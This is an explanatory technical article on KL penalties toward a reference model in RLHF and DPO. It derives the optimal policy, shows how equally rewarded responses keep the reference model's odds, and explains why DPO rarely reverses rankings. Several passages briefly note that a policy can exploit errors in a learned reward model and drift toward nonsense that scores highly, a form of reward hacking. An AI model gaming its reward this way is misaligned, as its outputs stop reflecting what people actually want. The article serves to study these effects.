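# Effects of KL regularisation toward a reference model in preference optimisation

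## Reference models, KL penalties and preference training

KL regularisation toward a reference model is a standard technique in training language models on human preferences. Developers start with a model that already answers questions tolerably well, keep a frozen copy as the reference model, and train the original to produce responses that score higher with people or a program standing in for them. During training, they subtract from the score a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's output departs from what the reference model would have produced. The penalty is used because the score is imperfect, and optimising it without restraint can produce nonsense. But the penalty discourages changes to the reference model's bad behaviour as well as its good behaviour. How far behaviour can move depends on the size of the penalty relative to the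 reward for changing.

### Policies, preferences and rewards

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over responses y to a prompt x. This distribution is called a policy, a term from reinforcement learning, and is usually written π(y | x).

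A model that has only been pretrained on web text continues documents and does not reliably answer requests. To fix this, developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which they collect prompts with good responses and train the model to make those responses more probable. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, used about 13,000 training prompts for this step.

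People often find it easier to compare two answers than to write a good one, so the next step runs on comparisons. A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, the chosen one and the rejected one. To get from such choices to a numerical score, developers need some assumption about where the choices come from. Most use the Bradley–Terry model, on which every response has a hidden reward r, and the probability that a labeller chooses response A over response B is

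p(A over B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)).

When two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% predicted chance of being chosen. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a lead of 2.2 points raises it to 90%. Only the difference matters, so adding five points to every response to a prompt leaves the predictions unchanged. This assumption is strong because it rules out circular preferences and combines the views of labellers who want opposite things into a single score, but it makes fitting easy. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to output scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

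In the last step, the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang and colleagues used 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning, and their labellers preferred the outputs of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The last step also introduces the reference model, which is normally the frozen SFT model. The policy starts as an identical copy of it, so the KL penalty starts at zero.

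### KL divergence

For a given prompt, the divergence from the policy to the reference model is

KL(π ‖ ref) = Σ π(y | x) · ln( π(y | x) / ref(y | x) ),

where the sum runs over all possible responses. In words: draw a response from the policy, work out how many times likelier the policy was to produce it than the reference model, take the natural logarithm, and average over many draws. The unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

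Suppose that on some medical question the reference model opens with a disclaimer 90% of the time, and that training has brought the policy down to 50%. Suppose too that nothing else has changed, so that after the opening the two models continue alike. The sum then has two terms:

0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.1) = −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51 nats.

(If the continuations differ as well, the figure can only go up.)

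### The penalised objective

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the training objective in its standard form:

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π(y | x) ‖ ref(y | x) ).

The first term is the expected reward, which is the reward model's score averaged over the training prompts and over responses sampled from the policy. The second is the KL penalty, also averaged over prompts. The coefficient β is the amount of reward subtracted per nat of KL divergence. At β = 0 there is no penalty, and a very large β keeps the policy very close to the reference model. The exact solution is the reference distribution reweighted toward high-reward responses.

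At β = 0.1, shifting from 90% disclaimers to 50% incurs a KL penalty of 0.051 in reward units. The shift moves 40 percentage points of probability to responses without the disclaimer, so it raises the net reward if those responses score at least 0.13 higher, but not if they score only 0.05 higher. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so β means little without the reward scale. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) reports a coefficient of 0.05 for most runs and 0.0325 for runs with larger reward models, but those values do not carry over to a reward model with a different scale.

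Nobody can sum over all possible responses, so in practice developers estimate the penalty from samples. They replace the reward of each sampled response by

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · ln( π(y | x) / ref(y | x) ).

The KL adjustment can raise or lower the reward for a single response. In the example, a response without the disclaimer loses 0.161 because the policy produces it five times as often as the reference model, while a response with the disclaimer gains 0.059. Averaged over the policy's responses, this gives the penalty of 0.051 calculated earlier. Since the logarithm of a response's probability is a sum over its tokens, the adjustment can also be calculated token by token. In the set-up of *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, the reward model's score is added only at the last token, while the KL term is applied at every token.

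### Which way round

KL divergence is not symmetric. The penalty puts the policy first and averages over the policy's samples. This is commonly called the reverse KL, as in Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The forward KL puts the reference model first and averages over its samples. Supervised fine-tuning also minimises a forward KL, but with the training data first.

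For the disclaimer example, the forward divergence is 0.37 nats, not far from the penalty of 0.51, but the two differ sharply at the extremes. If the policy drops the disclaimer altogether, the penalty is ln 10, or 2.3 nats, which subtracts 0.23 from the reward at β = 0.1. The forward divergence is then infinite, because the reference model often produces something that the policy never does. If the policy instead gives some probability to a response that has none under the reference model, the penalty is infinite and the forward divergence need not be. The penalty in its usual direction is therefore finite when a policy abandons a habit, and largest for behaviour that the reference model would hardly ever show.

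### Clipping, and staying close without a penalty

Two other things keep a policy near an earlier one, and it is easy to credit the penalty with their work.

One is a limit on the size of each update. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, the algorithm that InstructGPT and other early RLHF systems used for the reinforcement learning step. In each round, the current policy generates a batch of samples, and PPO makes several passes of updates over that batch. For each sampled action, PPO tracks the ratio of the action's probability under the updated policy to its probability under the policy that generated the batch. To keep training stable, clipping removes the incentive to push this ratio further once it leaves a band, say 0.8 to 1.2, in the direction that improves the objective. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled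 so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1, PPO averaged 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 with no limit on updates.

The "old" policy here is the one that generated the current batch, and the next round replaces it, so clipping doesn't limit how far the policy can move in total. An opening with a probability of 10% can go to 12% in one round and 14.4% in the next, and at that rate it passes 89% after twelve rounds. A KL penalty toward a frozen model applies to the policy's total divergence from that model, however small the steps.

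The term "KL penalty" can refer to a penalty between successive policies or to one toward a fixed reference model. Schulman and colleagues tested the first kind, with a coefficient β, and found that it did somewhat worse than clipping, which also compares successive policies. Colletti and Holzinger (2026) have since proved in *KLip-PPO* that clipping has exactly the same gradient as a penalty of this first kind whose coefficient varies from sample to sample. Ouyang and colleagues updated the policy with PPO and included a penalty of the second kind, measured from the SFT model, in the reward.

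The other source of confusion is on-policy training, in which the model trains on responses generated by its current policy. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with a reward of 1 for success, 0 for failure, and no KL penalty. As accuracy on the new task rose, scores on unrelated benchmarks hardly changed. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar accuracy only with substantial drops on those benchmarks. Forgetting tracked the forward KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task. A quadratic function of this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment and 71% in the language models.

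Their explanation is that on-policy training can only reweight outputs the model already produces with some frequency, so it tends to reach a policy close to the starting model among the many that solve a task. The sampling seems to matter more than the algorithm. In the image experiment, supervised training on labels chosen to minimise the divergence caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

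Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) tested the KL penalty's contribution directly in *Retaining by Doing*. They trained Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters with GRPO, an algorithm that scores each response against others sampled for the same prompt, once with the penalty (β = 0.05) and once without it (β = 0). The balance between learning and forgetting was about the same in both cases, except for the Llama models on an instruction-following task. So a trained model's closeness to its starting point is not by itself evidence that a penalty kept it there. However, these experiments all used rewards that a program can check. A learned reward model has errors that a policy can exploit, and may pull the policy much further from its starting point.

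### Where the penalty came from

KL regularisation toward a reference predates RLHF for language models. In control theory, "KL control" means maximising a reward while penalising deviation from a prior policy. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, applied it to neural networks that generate sequences. They trained a network on existing melodies, kept a fixed copy, and then used reinforcement learning to make the melodies follow rules of music theory better, with the objective E[r]/c − KL. The constant c plays the role of β. They did not trust hand-written rules to capture what makes a melody good, so they wanted the network to keep what it had learned from real music. They also wanted varied output, which the penalty helps produce because −KL(π ‖ ref) equals the entropy of the policy (a measure of how spread out its responses are) plus the average log-probability of those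 responses under the reference model.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, combined the penalty with a reward model fitted to human choices, using a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. They repeated the entropy argument and added that the reward model is valid only near the text it was trained on. Their third reason applied to tasks such as continuing a story in a cheerful tone, where labellers judged only the style and the experimenters relied on staying close to the reference model to keep the text coherent and on topic.

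They also found that runs with the same β but different random seeds could end at quite different divergences. For some experiments, they therefore set a target divergence and used a controller to adjust β by at most 2% per step until the policy reached the target.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) kept two of the earlier reasons for the penalty, which were to preserve variety and to keep outputs within the range where the reward model is reliable. It measured the penalty relative to a model already fine-tuned on summaries. Ouyang and colleagues likewise used the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model as the reference, to limit over-optimisation of the reward model. These are good reasons for staying near some sensible distribution, but they don't justify preserving any particular habit that supervised fine-tuning happened to instil. The formula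 penalises departures from the reference model whether or not the habit is worth keeping.

### DPO and its place in 2026

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the policy on preference pairs with a loss derived from the KL-penalised objective, so it needs no separate reward model. The loss still includes the frozen reference model and β.

Technical reports from 2026 show that developers still use DPO, at different points in training. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) examines the OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 recipes, which use SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program checks a mathematical answer or runs a test on code. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) also puts DPO after SFT. The first attempt at DPO lowered benchmark accuracy,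 and the developers had to switch off the mechanisms that balance load between the model's expert sub-networks. *Thomson* (2026) describes two DPO stages, the second on research-agent data to prepare for reinforcement learning. *Limite 1B* (2026) describes a single short DPO stage after distillation from a larger model.

The Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) applies DPO after reinforcement learning, reversing the usual order. Its 8-billion-parameter model was trained with online DPO, in which the current policy generates fresh responses and a judge model picks the pairs. In a side experiment that started from the SFT model, online DPO raised the score on IFEval, a test of following checkable instructions, from 80.2 to 86.1. With offline DPO, which used a fixed set of responses from other models, the score was 80.0.

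In these reports, β is 0.1 for online DPO in *Apertus 1.5*, 25 for the offline stage of its 70-billion-parameter model, and 5 in *Limite 1B*. Much of the difference arises because the runs with large values divide each response's log-ratio by its length in tokens. For a 500-token response, a β of 25 therefore puts a weight of 0.05 on the undivided log-ratio.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning after pretraining, notes that work on verifiable reasoning and agents often skips preference tuning entirely. Lambert calls the explicit KL penalty the most popular regulariser in RLHF as of 2026, but observes in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* that many RLVR recipes for reasoning have no KL term.

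## What the best KL-penalised policy keeps from its reference model

For any prompt, bounded reward and positive β, exactly one policy maximises the penalised objective, and it has a short formula. Real training only approximates this policy, but the formula shows which features of the reference model would survive even with unlimited data and a perfect optimiser. It therefore helps distinguish features that the objective preserves from those that remain only because training is imperfect.

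### The formula and its proof

Take a single prompt and leave x out of the notation. Written as one sum, the penalised objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) · [ r(y) − β · ln( π(y) / ref(y) ) ].

Since r(y) equals β · ln exp(r(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β · Σ π(y) · ln( π(y) / ( ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) ) ).

The product ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) is almost a probability distribution. It is never negative, but its values don't add up to one. Dividing by their sum, Z, fixes that:

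π*(y) = ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

With this definition the objective becomes

J(π) = β · ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the KL divergence in the second is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique best policy. Rafailov and colleagues built DPO on this formula, and *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives essentially this proof. The proof assumes that the policy can be any distribution, but no actual network can represent every distribution, and no one can compute Z for a language model.

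Without the penalty, there may be no single best policy. If a checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, a policy that always repeats one correct answer gets the same expected reward as a policy that spreads its probability over all the correct answers. A small penalty breaks the tie. Dymetman shows that as β approaches zero, π* approaches the reference model with its wrong answers removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up to sum to one.

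### Comparing two responses

Dividing the formula for response A by the formula for response B cancels Z. Taking logarithms gives

ln( π*(A) / π*(B) ) = ln( ref(A) / ref(B) ) + ( r(A) − r(B) ) / β.

The log-odds of two responses under the best policy are their log-odds under the reference model plus the difference in their rewards divided by β. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025, presented at ICLR 2026) derives most of its results from this identity.

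In the earlier medical example, the reference model opens with a disclaimer 90% of the time, which is odds of 9 to 1, or 2.2 in log-odds. If all responses with a disclaimer share one reward and all direct answers share another, the identity holds for the two groups as it does for two single responses. If the direct answers' reward is 0.2 higher, then at β = 0.1 the reward term subtracts 2 from the disclaimer's log-odds, leaving 0.2, or a disclaimer rate of 55%. At β = 0.05 it subtracts 4, and the rate falls to 14%.

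| Reward lead of the direct answer | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 0.05 | 88% | 85% | 77% | 42% |
| 0.2 | 77% | 55% | 14% | 0.04% |

The top row shows inheritance most clearly. When two responses receive the same reward, the best policy keeps the reference model's exact odds between them, and lowering β does not change those odds. If responses receive the same reward with or without a disclaimer, a developer who wants fewer disclaimers has to change the reward, the reference model or the form of the objective.

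In the other rows, the direct answer becomes the more common one only when β is below the reward lead divided by the reference log-odds. That threshold is about 0.09 (0.2/2.2) for a lead of 0.2, and 0.023 for a lead of 0.05. A slight preference can therefore leave the reference model's ranking unchanged at ordinary values of β. When the reward favours a habit the reference model already has, that habit becomes more common. For example, if the disclaimer had the lead of 0.2, its rate at β = 0.1 would rise from 90% to 98.5%.

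Making the trained policy the new reference model and training again does not remove the odds inherited from the original reference model. If each round reaches its optimum on the same reward, k rounds multiply the original reference distribution by exp(r/β) k times. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that this gives the same result as a single round at β/k. The original reference distribution is therefore still a factor in the final policy.

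To keep answers varied, developers also reward the policy for at least one success in k attempts. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026) proved in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* that, for right-or-wrong rewards, the best policy for this objective has the same form as before, except that β varies from prompt to prompt and is larger on easy ones. This shifts optimisation pressure toward hard prompts, but the odds between two correct answers to the same prompt remain the same as in the reference model.

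### Responses the reference model never gives

A model's support is the set of responses to which it gives non-zero probability. Multiplying zero by exp(r/β) gives zero, so the best policy never produces a response outside the reference model's support, however high that response's reward.

Taken literally, this restriction hardly ever applies. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, notes that language models usually give every token some probability, though the probability of a whole sequence can be astronomically small. Any particular 500-word answer is improbable, so a tiny probability doesn't by itself show that a response is unusual for the model. The relevant measure is how often the reference model produces responses of that kind.

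If the reference model gives one kind of response a share of one in a million, the reference log-odds are −13.8. At β = 0.05, a reward lead of 1 adds 20 to the log-odds, which raises the share to 99.8%. The formula allows this near-total reversal, but training may not find it, because reinforcement learning can only reward responses that the policy has sampled. A run that draws 100,000 responses will probably never draw one of this kind. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that in large action spaces, paths outside the reference model's high-confidence set are practically unreachable by sampling. It also distinguishes staying within that set from copying the probabilities inside it. A KL penalty pulls the policy toward those probabilities, while the paper's proposed method only keeps the policy within the set.

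### Testing the formula, and correcting the reward

GX-Chen and colleagues first checked the identity on a policy with 100 possible outputs, trained for 3,000 gradient steps. Two groups of outputs had high rewards, 0.75 and 1.0, and the lower-reward group was more common under the reference distribution. By the identity, the policy should favour the more common group when β is above 0.132 and the higher-reward group when β is below it. The trained policy favoured the more common group at β = 0.15 and the higher-reward group at β = 0.10. When two groups had equal rewards, the final policy never favoured the one that was rarer under the reference.

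They then trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to output a random integer, either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either answer in the right format. Across several β values and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving only one answer, usually 1, which the starting model already favoured.

The formula alone may not explain this result. It preserves the starting odds between equally rewarded answers, so a rarer answer should stay rare and not vanish. Unless the starting odds were already extreme, some of the loss must come from the optimisation. Dymetman shows how this can happen in a model small enough for exact calculation, with 27 possible sequences, nine of them correct. The policy's structure prevents it from representing π*. At β = 0.1, training put 97% of the probability on one correct sequence and almost none on six others that together make up about 49% of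 π*. A policy that cannot match π* gains more from being reliably correct than from being varied. Even a policy class that does contain π* collapsed at small β when trained by gradient ascent. In practice, then, the reference model's most likely answer can end up with more probability than π* gives it.

The remedy of GX-Chen and colleagues is to change the reward so that the formula yields equal probabilities. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), sets a threshold for good responses and picks as an anchor z the good response that the reference model finds most probable. Every good response y then receives the reward

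r(z) + β · ( ln ref(z) − ln ref(y) ).

The second term cancels the reference model's preference among responses above the threshold, while responses below it keep their ordinary reward. If the disclaimer and the direct answer were each a single response above the threshold, at β = 0.1 the direct answer would receive a bonus of 0.1 × ln 9, or about 0.22, and the optimum would move from 90/10 to 50/50.

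On the 1-or-2 task, many MARA runs learned the format and still produced the two answers about equally often. For open-ended chat, the researchers trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model against one reward model and scored it with another. The score was 1.28 with RLOO, an ordinary policy-gradient method, and 1.45 with MARA added. Adding MARA also raised the average number of distinct kinds of answer from 3.88 to 4.14, compared with 4.01 before any training. That increase is about one standard error, and a measure of variety in meaning fell slightly, from 0.192 to 0.186. The gains were clearer with a forward KL penalty, which gave a score of 1.60 and an average of 4.62 distinct kinds of answer.

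The evidence that MARA changes which answers the policy keeps is strong on a task with two possible answers and modest on ordinary chat. The method also depends on the threshold, because it removes the reference model's influence among all responses that score above that threshold, including any that the reward model scores highly by mistake.

### When labellers disagree

What the policy inherits from its reference model matters differently when there is no best answer and the reward reflects divided opinion. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) proposes a standard for such cases called preference matching. By this standard, if 70% of labellers choose one answer and 30% the other, the policy should produce them in those proportions. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this means that a response's probability should be proportional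 to exp(r).

The KL-penalised optimum matches the labellers' odds only if β = 1 and the reference model is uniform over responses. At β = 1, the policy's odds are the labellers' odds multiplied by the reference model's. If labellers prefer a direct answer to a disclaimer by 70 to 30, and the reference model gives the disclaimer 90% of the time, the best policy still gives the disclaimer 79% of the time. This calculation already assumes a perfect reward model, so better data or a larger reward model would not help.

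Equally rewarded responses also keep their reference odds under other measures of divergence. Xiao and colleagues prove this for all f-divergences, which include both directions of KL. In each case the optimal policy multiplies the reference probability by an increasing function of the reward, and the choice of divergence changes only that function. GX-Chen and colleagues reach the same conclusion for forward KL, for responses within the reference model's support. Unlike the reverse KL optimum, the forward KL optimum can also include responses outside that support if they have a higher reward than any response within it.

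In an extreme case, which Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse, the reference model gives one of two responses nearly all the probability and the minority view disappears. When they sampled pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, the reference model's probability for one response relative to the other was usually close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences were much more evenly spread. They suspect that length is the cause, since every extra token lowers a response's probability. The result is weaker evidence about opinions than it seems, because a view that is improbable in one long wording may be common across all its wordings.

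Their first remedy drops the reference model and rewards the policy's entropy instead, which makes the optimal policy exactly proportional to exp(r). On OPT-1.3B it produced unreadable text. Perplexity, a measure of how improbable the tokens in a text are, was 2,344, compared with about 7 for ordinary RLHF. On Llama-2-7B the damage was slight, with a perplexity of 7.15 compared with 5.48. Nearly all possible token sequences are meaningless, and a reward model trained on sensible text does not reliably give them low scores.

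The second remedy therefore uses the reference model again, this time as a filter. Responses above a probability threshold under the reference model get the entropy term, and those below it get the usual KL penalty. Xiao and colleagues found that the divergence between the policy's preferences and the reward model's fell from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 on OPT-1.3B. A substantial mismatch remained, and on Llama the average response grew from 108 tokens to 254.

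Besides inheriting the reference model's odds, the best policy exaggerates majority preferences when β is below 1, and β is usually far below 1. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, show that when a share p of people prefer a response, its probability under the best policy is proportional to its probability under the reference model times p^(1/β). At β = 0.1, an 80/20 split between two responses that the reference model finds equally likely becomes 99.9999% to 0.0001%. Raising β reduces this exaggeration but preserves more of the reference model's bias, so adjusting β alone reduces one distortion only by increasing the other.

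Slocum and colleagues attribute this loss of variety to the KL penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to maximising expected reward and argues that the penalty counteracts collapse. The formula supports the second explanation of why the policy concentrates, since raising β always weakens the effect of the reward. But the penalty does determine the relative odds of equally rewarded responses.

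Slocum and colleagues propose splitting the penalty into two parts, which is useful on either account. One part is an entropy bonus with weight α, and the other is a term with weight β that favours responses with high probability under the reference model. In the optimal policy, the reference probability is then raised to the power β/α. If β is half of α and the reward is the same with or without the disclaimer, the disclaimer's odds fall from 9 to 1 to their square root, 3 to 1, and its rate falls from 90% to 75%. In their experiments, intermediate settings worked best, and quality declined when the entropy bonus was large.

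### DPO as a voting rule

If the reward summarises many people's choices, the optimal policy is in effect the result of an election in which the reference model has some weight. Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero (2026) formalise this in *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules*, where they treat DPO as a rule that takes a reference distribution and a set of ballots and returns a new distribution. Each response's new probability is proportional to its reference probability multiplied by its Bradley–Terry strength to the power 1/β, where the strength is the exponential of the response's fitted reward.

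The rule has some good properties. If a voter moves a response up in their ranking and nothing else changes, the response's probability never falls. If developers train on one set of ballots and then on another, using the first result as the new reference, the order of the sets also doesn't affect the final result.

Adding a voter who ranks a response first can lower that response's probability under the best KL-penalised policy. Holliday and colleagues found an example in CoVal, OpenAI's dataset of 1,399 sets of rankings over four responses, using reference probabilities from a Mistral base model and β = 0.1. One extra ballot cut the probability of its top-ranked response from 0.87 to 0.27. The new ballot also ranks the other three responses, so it can raise a rival's estimated strength. The policy raises estimated strengths to the power 1/β, here 10, which magnifies the change.

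At that β, such a failure occurred in 14% to 20% of the sets of rankings in which one ballot could shift a probability by at least 0.01. With a uniform reference distribution, the failures found were negligible. This suggests that a lopsided reference model both tilts the outcome and makes it respond oddly to individual votes.

The same example shows that a small reference probability can matter very little. The response that reached a probability of 0.87 had started at about 10⁻¹⁴. At β = 0.1, a strength ratio of about 25 to 1 among the voters is enough to offset that disadvantage. When Holliday and colleagues trained real models with DPO on these ballots, the results closely matched the formula and reproduced virtually all the failures. But each prompt had only four fixed responses, with ballots from about 17 people. On ordinary preference data, DPO often stops well short of its optimum.

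### Whether the inheritance is a bias

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the reference model as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence and π* as the posterior. In this view, when two responses have equal reward, the evidence favours neither, so the policy keeps the reference model's odds between them. Xiao and colleagues later start from the same formula but call this result a bias. The disagreement is about what the reference model's probabilities mean and what the policy is for, not about the mathematics.

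The Bayesian defence assumes that the reference model contains information that the reward lacks. This is plainly true for fluency and coherence, since OPT-1.3B produced unreadable text when Xiao and colleagues discarded the prior. But their filtered version recovered readable text without keeping the reference odds among the responses that passed the filter, so ruling out nonsense doesn't require copying every proportion.

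A second premise is that a response's frequency can serve as a proxy for its merit. A reference model that uses disclaimers 90% of the time does so because the people or models that wrote its training examples did. The formula gives this habit the same weight whether it reflects a considered judgement or a house style that nobody examined.

A Bayesian update should leave the prior alone when there is no evidence. But ten thousand comparisons that split evenly are good evidence that people find the two responses equally acceptable. The reward model gives the responses equal rewards in that case and also when it has learned nothing relevant, so the optimal policy keeps the reference model's relative probabilities for them in both cases. This seems the strongest reason to call the inheritance a bias where labellers have directly judged the habit in question.

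The critics' premise also has limits. Xiao and colleagues require preference matching only for prompts without a single correct answer, since a model shouldn't give a wrong sum 30% of the time just because 30% of labellers chose it. Korbak and colleagues hold that even a perfect reward would not justify a model that gives only the highest-scoring response, because variety and calibrated uncertainty have value. One can reply that if variety is valuable, the reward should include it, and that there is no special reason to keep the reference model's particular kind. This reply is persuasive for a model that makes decisions, but less so for one meant to represent a range of plausible human text.

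Korbak and colleagues concede that their account gives little guidance on choosing settings such as β, which determines how much weight the prior receives. Someone can therefore accept that the reference model is a reasonable prior and still think that a policy with 55% disclaimers gives it too much weight. The defence works best for what labellers take for granted, such as grammar and staying on topic, and worst for optional habits that they have seen and shown no preference for.

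### How far the best policy can move

The objective also limits the total movement. The reference model has a KL penalty of zero, so its value under the objective is just its expected reward. The best policy must do at least as well:

E[r under π] − β · KL(π ‖ ref) ≥ E[r under ref].

Rearranging gives

KL(π ‖ ref) ≤ ( gain in expected reward ) / β.

In the disclaimer example with a reward lead of 0.2 and β = 0.1, the disclaimer rate falls from 90% to 55% and the expected reward rises by 0.07. Dividing that rise by β gives an upper bound of 0.7 nats on the KL divergence from the reference model, and the actual divergence is 0.41 nats. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 is at most 10 nats from its reference model on any prompt.

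A KL divergence of ten nats allows very large changes in behaviour. Dropping the disclaimer altogether takes only 2.3 nats. Dymetman shows that raising a success rate from p to 1, without changing the relative probabilities of the successful answers, takes −ln p nats. That is 4.6 nats for something the reference model does 1% of the time and 13.8 for something it does once in a million responses. So a KL divergence of a few nats doesn't ensure that a policy still behaves like the reference model, since the policy could have completely lost a common refusal or adopted a behaviour that was rare in the reference model.

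The bound rises with the reward gain, whether or not the outputs have actually improved. If the reward model gives very high scores to some kind of nonsense, the bound allows the policy to move far toward it. When the reward gain is zero, the bound is zero and the best policy is the reference model.

A trained policy satisfies the bound only if it does at least as well as the reference model on the penalised objective, and even then only on average over prompts. Reinforcement learning with the penalty in the reward pushes the policy toward this condition. DPO never computes the divergence on the policy's own responses, so it can produce a policy that violates the bound.

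## Why DPO seldom reverses the reference model's rankings

The optimal KL-penalised policy reverses the reference model's ranking of two responses whenever the lower-ranked response's reward advantage, divided by β, exceeds the reference model's log-odds in favour of the other response. In experiments, DPO corrects few of the pairs that the reference model ranks wrongly, even though it trains on pairs with a recorded winner. This is partly because of the loss itself, and partly because of when developers stop training and which responses they pair.

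### Deriving the loss

The closed-form optimum gives the policy in terms of the reward. DPO uses it the other way round. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · ln( π*(y | x) / ref(y | x) ) + β · ln Z(x).

The term β · ln Z(x) is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels from the reward difference in the Bradley–Terry model. Write w for the chosen response and l for the rejected one, and leave x out again. The probability that a labeller chooses w is then

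p(w over l) = σ( β · ln( π*(w) / ref(w) ) − β · ln( π*(l) / ref(l) ) ),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) turns a difference in rewards into a probability. DPO replaces π* with the policy in training and minimises the negative logarithm of this probability over the recorded choices. The quantity β · ln(π(y) / ref(y)) is called the implicit reward, because it takes the place of the reward model's score.

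Regrouping the four probabilities shows where the reference model enters:

loss = −ln σ( β · (m + c) ), with m = ln( π(w) / π(l) ) and c = ln( ref(l) / ref(w) ).

Here m is the policy's margin, which is positive when the policy ranks the pair correctly, and c is the reference log-ratio, which is positive when the reference model ranks it wrongly. The loss depends on m + c, the amount by which the policy's margin exceeds the reference model's, rather than on m alone.

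At the start of training, the policy is a copy of the reference model, so m = −c and the lead is zero. Every implicit reward is also zero, so every pair has the same loss, ln 2 (about 0.693), however badly the reference model ranks it.

### How a pair's influence fades

The derivative of the loss with respect to the policy's margin is

−β · σ( −β · (m + c) ).

The σ factor weights each pair in the gradient by the probability, according to the implicit rewards, that a labeller would choose the rejected response. This weight starts at 0.5 for every pair and falls as the chosen response's implicit reward rises relative to the rejected one's. It does not depend on whether the policy ranks the pair correctly.

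Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) call this "premature satisfaction" in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*. In their example, β is 1, the reference model favours the rejected response by 3 nats, and training has reduced that margin to 1 nat. The policy still ranks the pair wrongly, but its 2-nat improvement over the reference has already cut the weight to 0.12. At β = 0.1, the same improvement would leave the weight at 0.45, so the fading is serious only when β times c is large.

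A theorem by Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, states how low the loss must go. A policy ranks a pair correctly if and only if its loss on that pair is at most −ln σ(βc). The proof is short. The loss falls steadily as m rises, and at m = 0, where the policy gives both responses the same probability, it equals −ln σ(βc). At β = 0.1 this gives:

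| Reference log-ratio c | Loss at the start | Loss at which the ranking reverses | Weight at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 0.693 | 0.589 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.693 | 0.313 | 0.27 |
| 50 | 0.693 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 |
| 100 | 0.693 | 0.000045 | 0.000045 |

The first row corresponds to odds of 9 to 1, as in the disclaimer example, and DPO can reverse such a ranking while reducing the loss only slightly. But c compares two complete texts, and small differences in probability add up over hundreds of tokens, so values of 50 or more are common. For those pairs, the loss can fall by 99% while the ranking stays wrong.

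Chen and colleagues extend the result to identity preference optimisation (IPO), a variant of DPO that pulls the policy's lead toward a fixed target of 1/(2τ), where τ sets the strength of regularisation. If c is greater than the target, a policy with zero loss ranks the pair wrongly. At τ = 0.1, the target is only 5 nats. IPO therefore rules out large reversals by design, whereas DPO's loss keeps falling as the lead grows, though by less and less.

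### Rankings before and after training

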